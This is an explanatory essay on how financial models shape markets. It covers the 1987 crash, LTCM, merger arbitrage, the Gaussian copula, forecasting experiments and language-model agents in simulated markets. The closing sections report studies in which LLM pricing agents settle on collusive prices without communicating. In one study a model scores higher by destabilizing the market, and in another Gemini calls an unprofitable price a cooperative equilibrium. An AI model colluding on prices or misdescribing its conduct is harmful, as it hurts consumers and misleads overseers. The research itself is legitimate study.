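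The losses nearly bankrupted many of the firms that kept the options and futures exchanges running. MacKenzie suggests that the volatility skew that followed was partly a collective defense against another such crisis. He considers the skew too large to be only a correction for the model's underestimate of how often extreme price movements occur.

The main official inquiry, the Brady Commission, found that selling by portfolio insurers played a major part in the crash. MacKenzie is more cautious, writing that nobody can prove that portfolio insurance made the crash worse or decisively show that it played no part. The timing of the sales doesn't settle the matter, because funds following this rule would sell during a crash whether or not they were helping to cause it. To measure their effect, an investigator would need to know how far prices would have fallen if the funds had kept their shares.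 Banks also refused credit that day to securities firms they feared would fail, which could have forced those firms to sell shares too.

MacKenzie and Bamford identify two further routes to counterperformativity, neither of which involves hedging. First, financial firms can make a model less accurate by exploiting it when regulators or other overseers rely on it, and their example is the banking crisis of 2007–08. Second, people can adopt a model to prevent what it describes. MacKenzie and Bamford say this happened with models advocated by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, in which extreme price movements are far more common.

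### Whether prices would have converged anyway

Brisset makes the strongest challenge to MacKenzie and Millo in *On Performativity* (2017). He argues that the Black-Scholes-Merton model never became self-fulfilling, and that the 1987 crash proves the financial world never fitted the model's underlying theory.

Brisset's argument is convincing about share prices. Economists had found in the 1960s that large movements were much more common than in the random walk that the formula assumes. The assumption was therefore already wrong when the exchange opened, and trading on the model did not make it true. But MacKenzie and Millo's case is mainly about option prices, and traders could bring the prices of different options into line with the model even if it was wrong about shares. Brisset's objection therefore limits their claim without refuting it, since trading on the model may still have made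 option prices more consistent.

The formula may also have been correct, and traders gradually learned to price options properly. Option prices already had some features of the model before 1973, and the economic historians Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh argue that investors had long understood intuitively what determines an option's value. MacKenzie agrees that not every formula could have succeeded. If traders had adopted one that gave half the right price, the call option worth $5 in the earlier example would have sold for $2.50. Anyone could then have bought the option, sold the copy for $5, and kept the difference. Sellers would have kept losing money until they gave up the formula.

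MacKenzie rejects the idea that the formula was simply correct because the flat line disappeared in 1987 and did not return. If it had been the only stable way for a mature market to price options, he argues, it should have come back. Its disappearance shows that other patterns were possible, but doesn't explain why the line was flat before the crash. Traders might have underestimated the danger of a crash until they experienced one, and their beliefs about shares could then explain both the earlier pattern and its end.

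Another possible explanation is that trading conditions improved for other reasons. The New York Stock Exchange abolished fixed commissions on May 1, 1975, and index futures, introduced in 1982, made it far cheaper to buy or sell a whole basket of shares. Lower costs let traders profit from smaller discrepancies, which would narrow the gaps whatever model they used. MacKenzie says that most of these changes owed little directly to the model and more to new technology, politics and the growing influence of free-market economics. The exemption from Regulation T was directly connected to the model, since the rule referred to the model's delta.

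The historical record is good evidence of how the model could have changed prices, and of the order of events. Traders had the formula from the first day and used it to sell options that looked expensive, and the gaps between market prices and the model's prices then narrowed. But commissions on the Chicago exchange were falling during the same years, and nobody can observe how prices there would have developed without the model, so we cannot tell from the record how much of the narrowing the model caused.

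The closest available comparison is with South Africa. Moore and Juh found that options sold to ordinary investors on the modern Johannesburg exchange were priced about as badly as options had been in the early twentieth century, although the formula had long been public. MacKenzie infers that the model affected prices in Chicago partly because many market makers there competed openly on price. But the comparison fits equally well with the view that competition among market makers would have corrected prices without the model.

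## How trading firms that watched one another came to fail together

A public formula linked the Chicago option traders. Firms can also become linked by copying each other's positions or by working out each other's opinions from market prices. Sociologists have studied these links by interviewing traders and watching them work.

### Imitation and Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund run by the bond trader John Meriwether and former colleagues from the investment bank Salomon Brothers. Its partners included Merton and Scholes, who had helped create the option formula. In *Arbitrage*, a chapter of *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie reconstructs the fund's near-collapse in 1998 from price data and interviews with its partners and with traders at other firms.

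LTCM looked for similar assets whose prices differed for reasons it thought were temporary. Royal Dutch and Shell shares, for example, were claims on the income of a single group of companies, split in a fixed ratio. In 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than that ratio implied. LTCM bought Shell shares and sold borrowed Royal Dutch shares, so it would profit if the premium shrank, whatever happened to the oil price or the stock market. The profit on such trades was small relative to their size, so the fund borrowed heavily. Early in 1998, its positions were about 27 times its capital, the same as the average for the five largest investment banks at the end of that year.

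LTCM held many unrelated trades in several countries. In five years of data, the correlations between them were 0.1 or less, and LTCM tested its portfolio with correlations of about 0.3 to be safe. During the crisis, the correlations rose to about 0.7.

Past data had given little warning because the trades had become connected in a new way, through the firms that held them. LTCM earned 59% before fees in 1995, and other firms wanted similar profits. Some had already copied Meriwether's group when it was at Salomon. Richard Roll, who headed mortgage securities research at Goldman Sachs from 1985 to 1987, told MacKenzie how. When the group bought a security that looked barely attractive in another firm's model, that firm's staff would adjust the model until the security looked attractive. Other firms found the same opportunities independently. By 1998, banks and hedge funds together held much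 of what LTCM held, and MacKenzie calls these overlapping positions a "superportfolio".

When firms hold the same positions, borrowing can make them lose money together. Suppose a fund has $4 million of its own money and $100 million of positions, half in trade A and half in trade B, and its lenders allow positions of up to 25 times its capital. If A loses 2%, the fund loses $1 million. Its remaining $3 million supports only $75 million of positions, so it must sell $24 million of the $99 million it still holds. If it sells $12 million of each trade, the price of B falls. Other firms that hold B then lose money, even if they never held A.

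In July 1998, Salomon's new owner closed the bank's American arbitrage desk and quickly sold its positions. On August 17, Russia defaulted on its ruble debt, and firms with losses in Russia sold other assets to raise cash. Some managers ordered sales out of alarm, and some traders had to sell because they had reached their risk limits. Hedge funds sold because they expected their investors to withdraw money. LTCM had avoided such withdrawals by requiring investors to stay for at least three years, but it still lost 44% of its capital in August.

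The rise in correlations explains only part of that loss. LTCM's risk model implied that the fund's value would typically move by about 4% in a month. For 13 equally risky positions, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 would increase the typical monthly move to about 6%. The August loss was more than seven times that 6%, so the individual trades must also have moved much further than the model implied.

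LTCM had expected other traders to limit such movements. If a price gap widened, the trade became a better bargain, and firms with money to spare should have bought. Suppose outside news widens a gap by 10 units, and traders' purchases narrow it by 0.5 units for each unit of the final widening. The gap ends up 6.7 units wider. If the same traders are short of money and sell instead, and their sales widen the gap by 0.5 units for each unit of the final widening, it ends up 20 units wider. The feedback changes sign even though no firm has changed its model. A fixed distribution map can't represent this change because it makes prices depend only on the firms' models, while in 1998 prices also depended on how much capital the firms had left.

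In September, traders began to react to what they believed LTCM held. On September 2, Meriwether wrote to investors about the August losses, and his letter was on the internet within minutes. The price of hurricane bonds, which pass the risk of hurricane damage from insurers to investors, fell by 20% that day because LTCM owned some. Banks that had bought options from LTCM expected it to fail, so they valued the options as highly as they plausibly could, which forced the fund to hand over more collateral. This cost it about $1 billion, nearly half of its September losses. Fourteen banks then put in $3.6 billion and took over 90% of the fund. LTCM had been right about the Royal Dutch premium, which at times exceeded 17% during the crisis and disappeared in 2001, but it did not have enough money to hold the trade until then.

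Many economists would explain the same events as a "flight to quality", in which frightened investors everywhere prefer safe assets that are easy to sell. MacKenzie agrees that this happened, and uses prices to test whether sales of shared positions added to it. One test uses swap spreads, the difference between the fixed rate on an interest-rate swap (a contract to exchange fixed for floating interest payments) and the yield on a similar government bond. A flight to quality should widen these spreads everywhere. Sales of LTCM-style positions should move them against the fund's bets, so spreads should narrow where it had bet on widening.

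| Country | LTCM's bet on the spread | June–July 1998 | September 1998 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Narrowing | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | Narrowing | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| Japan | Neutral overall | 34 | 41 | 7 |
| France | Widening | 17 | 23 | 6 |

The spreads, measured in hundredths of a percentage point, widened most where LTCM had bet they would narrow, as MacKenzie's explanation predicts. Price data were available for nine of the fund's thirteen major positions, and all nine fit that explanation. Five of them conflict with the idea that a flight to quality was the only cause, and the other four may too.

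The test is suggestive, but the four countries differed in other ways, and the data came from the fund that Meriwether's group founded after LTCM. Nobody knows exactly what the imitators held, so MacKenzie uses LTCM's own portfolio as a stand-in. The test therefore can't separate sales by imitators from the September run on LTCM, which would have moved the same prices in the same direction. The interviews explain why firms sold, but a trader who knew only one firm's positions could not say how far the firms' combined sales had moved a price.

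MacKenzie also compares 1998 with September 2001, when the attacks on New York and Washington set off another flight to quality. Interviewees estimated that other firms had perhaps a tenth as much capital in such trades by then as in 1998. No comparable crisis followed, and the successor fund's return that month was close to zero.

### How merger traders checked their models against rivals

Firms can also be linked without copying one another. For *From dissonance to resonance*, Beunza and Stark (2012) visited the trading room of a large investment bank more than 60 times between autumn 1999 and spring 2003. They studied traders who bet on whether announced company mergers would go through.

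Suppose a company's shares cost $20, and a buyer offers $30 for each. If the shares then rise to $29, and would return to $20 without the deal, the price implies a 90% chance of success. Merger traders compare this implied probability with their own estimate. A large difference suggests that other traders know something they have missed.

Beunza and Stark watched the desk make the comparison on March 27, 2003, the morning after Career Education announced that it would buy Whitman Education, a smaller company. The desk judged the merger likely to succeed and quickly bid for 10,000 Whitman shares. Two hours later, the shares were still trading 10% below the value of the offer. The traders wondered what they had missed. They searched a news database and found nothing, then phoned a broker, who said that hardly anyone else was making the trade. They concluded that rivals had overlooked the deal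 and decided to buy more. The merger went through in July, and the desk earned an annualized return of 17%.

Disagreeing with the market led these traders to do more research, whereas in the usual theory of herding, people copy others to save effort. But the check works only if some rivals would notice what a desk has missed. Suppose each of five desks has a 20% chance of overlooking a fatal obstacle to a deal. All five will overlook it about once in 3,000 deals if they do independent research, but once in five if they all rely on databases with the same gap. In both cases, traders can tell from the price only that the desks agree, not whether their research was independent.

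The planned merger of General Electric and Honeywell failed in this way. On June 12, 2001, the European Commission declared its opposition. It had never blocked a merger that American regulators had approved, and according to the manager of the trading room, everyone's database lacked a field for European refusal. Press coverage of the Commission's concerns had jumped in late February, but the gap between the two companies' share prices barely moved. The desk read the narrow gap as confirmation of its view. The manager recalled encouraging the senior trader to raise the bet from "four million" to "six million". The desk lost $6 million, and merger traders as a group lost more than $2.8 billion.

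Beunza and Stark call this magnification of a shared mistake "resonance", and argue that losses would have been far smaller without it. The manager's figures suggest a more modest effect. If the desk would have lost $4 million without the reassurance, resonance caused a third of its loss and the original oversight caused the rest. A third of the $2.8 billion would be about $0.9 billion, but that is a guess based on one desk. Beunza and Stark were not present when the merger collapsed, and relied on what the manager and the senior trader told them afterwards. At least one hedge fund, Atticus Global, bet against the merger and made 10%.

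The merger traders' forecasts had little effect on whether a merger went ahead, since the companies and regulators decided that. The feedback acted on the price that the traders used to check their forecasts. Each purchase narrowed the gap between the target's share price and the offer price, which made the merger look more certain to everyone else. Unlike firms in the mathematical games, which learn only from outcomes, the merger traders treated their rivals' beliefs as evidence months before the outcome was known.

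### A model that banks distrusted but kept

A bank may also use the same model as its rivals because its own accountants expect it to. *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* and its companion article, *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (both MacKenzie and Spears, 2013), trace how this happened with the Gaussian copula, a family of models for estimating losses on a pool of loans or bonds. The articles draw on 114 interviews, 29 of them with "quants", the specialists who build financial models.

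Banks used the model to value collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which divide the income and losses from a pool of debt into slices. The lowest slice takes the first losses, and the highest loses money only if many borrowers default. The value of the highest slice therefore depends heavily on whether borrowers tend to default together, which the model describes with a correlation. A single correlation should have fitted every slice of the same pool, but it never did. Quants saw the mismatch as a fault in the model, and no interviewee thought traders could profit from it, so arbitrage did not remove the mismatch, though it had narrowed the gaps in option prices.

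Eight quants spoke to the researchers before the financial crisis began in summer 2007. Five gave an opinion of the model, and four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The group is small, but hindsight about the crisis can't have influenced their answers.

Traders kept using the model partly because it gave those at different banks a common language. Two traders could agree on a correlation of 12% in the evening and work out the final price the next morning, after the market had moved. The model also affected traders' pay. If a trader sells a ten-year deal for $100 million, the model values it at $95 million, and the accountants accept that value, the bank can record the $5 million profit immediately, and it counts toward the trader's next bonus. Otherwise the bank might record $0.5 million a year, and the trader would probably have left before the deal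 ended. Accountants and auditors were more willing to accept values from the model that everyone else used. Risk controllers also used it to judge whether a trader had offset the risks of a deal.

A pricing service called Totem added to the pressure. Every month it sent banks a set of imaginary CDOs to value, then showed each bank the others' anonymized answers, unless that bank's own prices were too far from the average. If banks had adopted the previous month's average, the feedback multiplier would have been exactly one, and any price they shared would have persisted, however wrong. Real trading in standardized CDOs prevented that, but a bank with an unusual model still had to explain it to its accountants.

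One quant told MacKenzie and Spears that a bank using even a much better model could lose money for years, because other banks would go on setting prices with the old one. J.P. Morgan's quants had developed the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it for its own valuations only a year later, because everyone else had. These banks could refit the correlations whenever prices changed. But unlike the firms in the mathematical games, they could not simply switch to whichever model fit best, because they would have had to convince accountants, auditors and risk controllers.

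Despite their doubts, the traders lost money together. By 2005, many hedge funds had sold insurance against default on the lowest slices of standardized CDOs and bought it on the next slices up. This combination protected them against a general rise in the risk of default, but not against trouble at one or two companies, which would mostly hurt the lowest slice. On May 5, the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford to junk status. According to interviewees, one large fund then closed its position, which moved prices against the others and led them to close theirs. On some days, no correlation value could make the standard model match market prices. MacKenzie and Spears could not confirm which fund had started the selling. One interviewee denied that anyone had been foolish enough to think the model made the trade safe.

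Matching failed more often in the crisis of 2007–08, and the banks responded by modifying the model. The largest losses came from rating agencies' use of similar models to rate CDOs built from mortgage securities, with only modest correlations between those securities. Financial firms then designed CDOs to get high ratings from these models, an example of the counterperformativity that MacKenzie and Bamford describe. Citigroup alone lost $34 billion on such CDOs, while an interviewee estimated that the banks' own users of the standard model lost around a billion dollars each.

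### When traders cannot explain their own systems

The merger traders could say afterwards what their databases had lacked, but firms that trade with machine learning may find that harder. Borch's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), based on more than a decade of fieldwork and over 200 interviews, describes firms whose models generate trading strategies themselves and are opaque even to their designers. Hansen and Borch interviewed 182 people in finance for *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine-learning-driven finance* (2021), 45 of whom were applying machine learning to investment, trading or risk management. They conclude that firms use these models to reduce uncertainty about markets, but that the models introduce a deeper uncertainty.

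*The end of theory*, an essay based on 22 interviews, finds that machine-learning models in finance make little use of established theories such as Black-Scholes. In the 1970s, an option trader could predict roughly what a rival using Black-Scholes would buy if prices moved away from the formula's. A designer who can't explain a machine-learning model's trades has no comparable way to predict what rival models will do, or to find out whether they have the same blind spots.

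A firm can learn something about a new, opaque model by feeding it past prices and recording the orders it would place. But those prices were shaped partly by rivals' reactions to the trades made at the time. They do not show how rivals would have reacted to the model's orders, and the firm cannot run its rivals' systems to find out.

Interviews cannot show how strongly one firm's trading program affects another's. Designers can describe what they built a system to do and what has surprised them about it, but they see only their own side of the market. The programs mostly affect each other through electronic order books, the lists of outstanding offers to buy and sell, and usually much faster than a person could follow. To measure the effect, a researcher would need records that show which firm placed each order and when.

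## Experiments with people forecasting a price they jointly set

In a learning-to-forecast experiment, a small group of people forecasts a price for many rounds, and a computer calculates each price from their average forecast. The participants do not trade, and they earn more the closer their forecasts come to the price. Researchers set in advance how strongly the forecasts move the price, which they can only estimate when they study real trading firms.

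### One experiment with two price rules

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared two markets that differed only in the sign of the feedback. If f is the group's average forecast, the price p was

negative feedback: p = 60 − (20/21)(f − 60) + noise  
positive feedback: p = 60 + (20/21)(f − 60) + noise

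The noise was random, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The feedback multiplier s was −0.952 or +0.952, and each of the six people in a group contributed a sixth of it. Under both rules, a forecast shared by the whole group comes true, apart from the noise, only if it is 60. The negative rule represents a crop market, where farmers who expect a high price grow more and so lower the price. The positive rule represents a stock market, where buyers who expect a high price push it up.

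*Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), a working paper, describes the experiment, which took place in Amsterdam in February 2003 with 78 participants, mostly students. Six groups had negative feedback and seven had positive feedback, and each group forecast for 50 rounds. Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the price formula or anyone else's forecasts. A perfect forecast earned half a euro. The payment fell with the square of the error and reached zero at an error of 7.

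With negative feedback, prices swung widely at first and then stayed close to 60, in most groups well before round 10. With positive feedback, people agreed much sooner, but on the wrong price. Hommes (2013), in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, describes a group that settled on a price of about 30 within two or three rounds. Prices in the positive-feedback groups then moved slowly up and down around 60. The swings seemed to be shrinking in most groups, but in two the price hovered above 60 with no clear sign of settling there.

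A wrong price could last under positive feedback because people still earned well by forecasting it. If all six people forecast 30, the price is 31.4 and each earns about 96% of the maximum. Under negative feedback, the same forecasts produce a price of 88.6, and nobody earns anything.

### Why people did not behave like retrained models

If participants had simply retrained, using each price as their next forecast, the price would have approached 60 equally slowly under both rules. The gap would have shrunk by 4.8% a round, so a price that started at 30 would still have been about 18 away from 60 after ten rounds. It would have alternated above and below 60 under negative feedback and risen gradually from below under positive feedback. Real groups settled much faster than this under negative feedback, but repeatedly overshot 60 under positive feedback.

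Overshooting is what happens when people expect a trend to continue. Suppose each person forecasts the last price plus a fraction g of the last price change. Let x be the gap between the price and 60. Ignoring noise, the gap in round t is

x_t = s(1 + g)x_(t−1) − sg x_(t−2)

To find how the gap develops, suppose that each round multiplies it by a constant λ. Then

λ² − s(1 + g)λ + sg = 0

With s = 0.952, the solutions are complex numbers if g is between 0.64 and 1.56, so the price swings around 60. Each round multiplies the size of the swings by √(sg). At g = 1 this factor is 0.976, so the swings shrink by only 2.4% a round. A full swing up and down takes about 29 rounds, after which the swings are half their original size. If g is above 1.05, sg exceeds 1 and the swings grow.

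Trend-following also amplifies noise. At g = 1, the experiment's small random shocks would in the long run keep the price swinging by about 7.5 around 60, compared with 1.6 if people used the last price as their forecast.

Under negative feedback, following the trend fails quickly. Any g above 0.025 makes the market unstable. If the first two prices are 70 and 50.5, people who add the full last change to the latest price (g = 1) forecast 31, and the next price is 87.7. They then forecast 125, and the formula gives a price below zero. Anyone who forecasts this way soon earns nothing and has good reason to stop.

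In the negative-feedback group that the working paper examines most closely, most people soon chose forecasts between the last price and their own last forecast. This is damped retraining. Under negative feedback, moving halfway removes about 98% of the gap between the forecast and the equilibrium price in one round, but damping slows an already slow approach when feedback is positive.

| Forecast | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
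|---|---|---|
| Last price | 0.952, switching sides | 0.952, staying on one side |
| Halfway from own last forecast to last price | 0.02 | 0.976, staying on one side |
| Last price plus the last change | 2.32, switching sides | 0.976, in slow swings |
| Last price plus 1.3 times the last change | 2.66, switching sides | 1.11, in slow swings |

The numbers are the factors by which the size of the gap, or of the swings, eventually changes each round.

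del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, report that participants' average trend coefficient, the equivalent of g, was 0.67 under positive feedback and zero under negative feedback. The signs fit the derivation, but 0.67 is too small to explain the long swings. If everyone had used g = 0.67 and no other rule, the swings would have faded by 20% a round.

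As an explanation, Hommes proposes that people switch between several forecasting rules, favoring those that have recently worked best. In a simulation of this process, trend-following rules stayed in use under positive feedback, while cautious adjustment came to dominate under negative feedback. The simulated prices closely matched the experimental ones, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the simulation's rules resemble ones that researchers had fitted to people's forecasts.

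### Weaker feedback and larger bubbles

The slow swings depend on a feedback strength close to one. Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008), in *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games*, showed this by changing the positive-feedback experiment one step at a time. They first gave a prize only to the best forecaster in each round, and then also told participants the price formula. Neither change made prices settle quickly. In both versions, more than a third of participants submitted extreme forecasts at some point, often of 999 or 1,000. If five people forecast 60 and the sixth forecasts 1,000, the price jumps to 209.

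Sonnemans and Tuinstra then went back to paying for accuracy and reduced the feedback from 0.952 to 2/3. Prices settled quickly in all six groups. One participant made a wild forecast in round 25, but prices returned to 60 within a few rounds. The derivation predicts this difference. With s = 2/3 and g = 1, swings fade by 18% a round, and they grow only if g is above 1.5. Knowing the formula may have helped these participants, but it had not been enough to stabilize prices when the feedback was 0.952.

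In another version, today's price depends on forecasts of tomorrow's, as it does for an asset that people buy to resell. The feedback is again 0.952, but participants must forecast two rounds beyond the last price they have seen. Someone who expects the last change to repeat therefore adds it twice, so g is 2. The price then moves away from 60 instead of swinging around it, and the gap grows by about 80% a round.

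Hommes, Sonnemans, Tuinstra and van de Velden published an experiment with this version in 2008. Large bubbles formed in five of the six groups, and prices rose as high as 15 times the asset's value of 60. Prices crashed once forecasts hit a limit of 1,000 that participants had not known about.

One or two reckless people might cause a bubble in a group of six. To test this, *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments* (Bao, Hennequin and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with groups of 21 to 32. Large bubbles formed in six of seven markets, and sooner than in the small groups. Individual errors did not cancel out, because people were following the same trend. Of six markets with about 100 people each, two had very large bubbles and three had stable prices. Some participants in those markets saw warnings that the asset was overvalued, which may have prevented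 some bubbles.

In these experiments the price depends on the average forecast, so adding people reduces each person's influence and leaves s unchanged. The experiments therefore do not test what happens when new firms add influence, as they do in the linear example.

### Language models as forecasters

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the original experiment with two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they queried in March and April 2024. Each market consisted of six copies of one model. The copies received the price history and a description of how the market worked, including the direction of the feedback.

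Both models followed trends under positive feedback but not under negative feedback, as people had. In the markets that most resembled the human ones, prices under negative feedback settled in 10 to 15 rounds with GPT-4 and in about 25 with GPT-3.5. Under positive feedback, prices went through long swings with GPT-3.5 but soon stabilized slightly above 60 with GPT-4. When GPT-4 could see only its most recent answer and reasoning, instead of the last three or more, prices failed to settle under either kind of feedback.

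One of the GPT-3.5 bubbles ended almost by accident. One copy of the model predicted in words that the price would keep rising, but gave a number 2.5 lower than its previous forecast. The price stopped rising, and the other copies eventually lowered their forecasts too.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in the asset version, again with six forecasters and 50 rounds. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three rounds. When all six forecasters were copies of one model, four models formed a bubble every time, and another did so in 40% of runs. Seven formed no bubbles but still made forecasting errors that a fully rational forecaster would not. The other three, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, stayed at or very near the asset's value of 60.

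Models that were stable in markets made up of their own copies did not reliably stabilize a mixed market. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market. Only two of them had formed bubbles when grouped with their own copies, but bubbles appeared in about half of 50 mixed runs, sometimes after 25 calm rounds.

They also placed either Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, which always formed bubbles. Both models began by forecasting 60, but switched to following the trend when those forecasts scored poorly. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict what the other forecasters would do, and averaged 536 points a round out of a possible 1,300. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously and scored 320. Bubbles formed and burst faster with Gemini-3-Flash than in a market of six Qwen3-14B copies, and formed more slowly with GPT-5 Mini. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy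 could thus score higher by making the market less stable.

Some of the models may have recognized the experiment, since its results had been public for years. When asked, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could identify it, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to a price formula that was not in its instructions. Qwen3-14B, whose bubbles were most like those of people, showed no sign of recognizing the experiment. Saxena and colleagues argue that recognition did not drive the main results, because no model could recall how high the bubbles had been, and none simply copied human behavior. The models could also work out the value of 60 from the dividend and interest rate in their instructions. Still, stable forecasts in a famous experiment are weak evidence of how a model would forecast in an unfamiliar market.

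Language models also follow trends when their forecasts have no effect on the outcome. In *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that models expected recent stock returns to continue, although individual stocks' returns tend to reverse. Changing the prompt did little to correct this.

### What carries over to firms' models

The math of trend-following is the same whether a person or a program makes the forecast. A firm's model follows trends if it gives positive weight to the latest change in demand or price, even if nobody designed it to. Retraining could remove this behavior, but how quickly depends on whether the feedback is positive or negative.

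Suppose all firms forecast the last price plus g times the last change, and then refit that rule to the prices they produced. The price moves by s for each unit the forecast moves, so the refitted trend coefficient is sg. Under positive feedback (s = 0.952), a coefficient of 1.3 becomes 1.24. Because the refit keeps 95% of the coefficient, the data appear to support the rule even though it is making the price swings grow. The firms would need five refits to bring the coefficient below 1.05. Under negative feedback (s = −0.952), the first refit gives −1.24, which shows that the trend does not continue.

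The experiments do not show how strong the feedback is in any real market, because the researchers chose its strength. Prices behaved very differently when they set it to 2/3 instead of 0.952. They also gave every forecaster equal influence over one shared price and made everyone update at the same time. Participants earned money only for accuracy, while a ride-hailing company earns it from fares and might prefer a less accurate forecast if it led to more profitable fares.

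The participants also had little information besides past prices. A company's model can use the weather and the concert calendar, so it may rely less on the latest price change. The equilibrium in the experiments stayed at 60, so the researchers knew that any lasting departure from it came from the forecasts. A company cannot be sure of this, because exogenous drift, such as the opening of a new stadium, can move the equilibrium in a real market.

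## Simulated markets of pricing and trading agents

The software that sets firms' prices or places their trades often pursues profit directly, unlike the forecasters in the last section. Researchers study how such programs affect one another by putting several in a simulated market. The researchers know the market's demand and costs exactly, and can rerun it with one thing changed.

### From Q-learning to language models

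Many pricing studies use a game that Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello introduced in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two sellers of similar products repeatedly set prices at the same time, using Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the payoff it expects from each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest entry, sometimes tries another, and adjusts the entry toward the payoff it receives. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, recounts that these sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price, to punish a rival's price cut, and then to return to the high price. In 2024 Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 in the same game and instructed it in writing to maximize long-run profit. Prices again rose above the competitive level without any communication, and how far they rose depended on seemingly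 innocuous wording in the prompt. Some researchers dispute that the Q-learners' high prices reflect a learned threat, and argue that programs can reach high prices simply because they tried too few alternatives.

### Four language models in one market

Every seller in those studies used the same program, but Lee gave each of four sellers a different one: Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite, Anthropic's claude-haiku-4-5, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and DeepSeek's deepseek-flash. These were the providers' cheapest models in September 2026, and Lee set their reasoning to the lowest level available. Below, Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek refer only to these versions.

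Each unit costs a seller 1 to supply, and customers choose among the four products or buy nothing, according to a logit formula. At the competitive price of 1.33, each seller earns 0.08 a round. A cartel would charge 2.05, and each member would earn 0.20. The models were prompted to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or undercutting, and were not given the demand formula. Each round they received a table of the last 20 rounds, along with a short plan and a note that they had written the round before.

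No model was retrained during the game. Feedback reached the models through the table and the notes, as it would at a firm that uses a ready-made language model to set prices.

Lee ran each of eleven combinations of sellers 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. Lee counted a run as settled if at most five of its last 50 rounds contained a price change of more than 0.005 by any seller.

| Sellers | Settled runs (of 20) | Average price | Profit index |
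|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 19 | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four Claude | 19 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four DeepSeek | 14 | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 0 | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 20 | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 14 | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 16 | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 1 | 2.06 | 0.35 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 3 | 1.55 | −0.04 |
| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | 2 | 1.55 | −0.11 |
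| One of each | 5 | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The profit index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the cartel profit. Prices and profits are averages over the last 50 rounds.

In markets without GPT, mixing models made no clear difference to whether prices settled. Prices settled in 52 of the 60 runs with four copies of one model and in 50 of the 60 mixed runs. This is too few runs to rule out a modest effect. The true share of runs in which prices settle could plausibly be anywhere from 16 percentage points lower to 9 points higher in mixed markets.

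Two GPT sellers were usually enough to stop a market from settling, even alongside models that settled reliably on their own. GPT's written plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay close to rivals' prices. If all sellers only move toward each other's prices, nothing favors one shared price over another, and small moves can add up to a large change across the market. In 14 of the 20 GPT-only runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two they fell below cost. In mixed markets, the other model treated GPT's small price changes as new information and responded to them, and GPT then responded to the other model's changes.

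Mixing models did affect price levels. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both usually cut their prices over the first 30 rounds and then mostly stopped changing them, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at high prices. But Gemini earned less than the models that followed it. In its markets with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and that six-cent gap gave DeepSeek clearly higher profits. An investigator who looked for the firm that gained most from high prices would therefore miss Gemini's role in keeping them high.

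The ranking of models is unlikely to last, because providers replace models every few months, and it may have changed even during the study. Lee collected the runs in two batches on consecutive days, and the profit index for two Gemini and two GPT sellers was 0.05 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second. One such gap among eleven combinations could be chance, but Lee could not rule out that a provider had changed its model overnight. The study also used a single prompt, and Fish and colleagues' results suggest that a different prompt might have produced different prices.

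### Flat prices with three different causes

A settled price can be competitive, collusive or a shared mistake, and Lee's runs appear to include all three. Half of the DeepSeek-only runs settled near the competitive price. In 17 of the 20 Claude-only runs, sellers earned close to a cartel's profit. In four Gemini-only runs, prices stayed at 3.00, all four sellers' opening price.

On a chart, each would be a flat line. What separates them is how much a seller could gain by changing its price alone, which Lee's demand formula makes it possible to calculate:

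| Price all four charge | Profit each | Best profit from changing price alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (competitive) | 0.08 | 0.08, by staying |
| 2.05 (cartel) | 0.20 | 0.36, by charging about 1.60 |
| 3.00 (Gemini's opening price) | 0.03 | 0.54, by charging about 1.79 |

At 3.00, most customers buy nothing, and sellers earn less than half of the competitive profit. In its notes, Gemini nevertheless described this price as a stable cooperative equilibrium. All 220 Gemini sellers in the study opened at exactly 3.00 without any coordination, before seeing any data, because they were copies of one model reading almost the same prompt. Someone who saw only the identical prices and the notes could easily mistake the sellers for a cartel.

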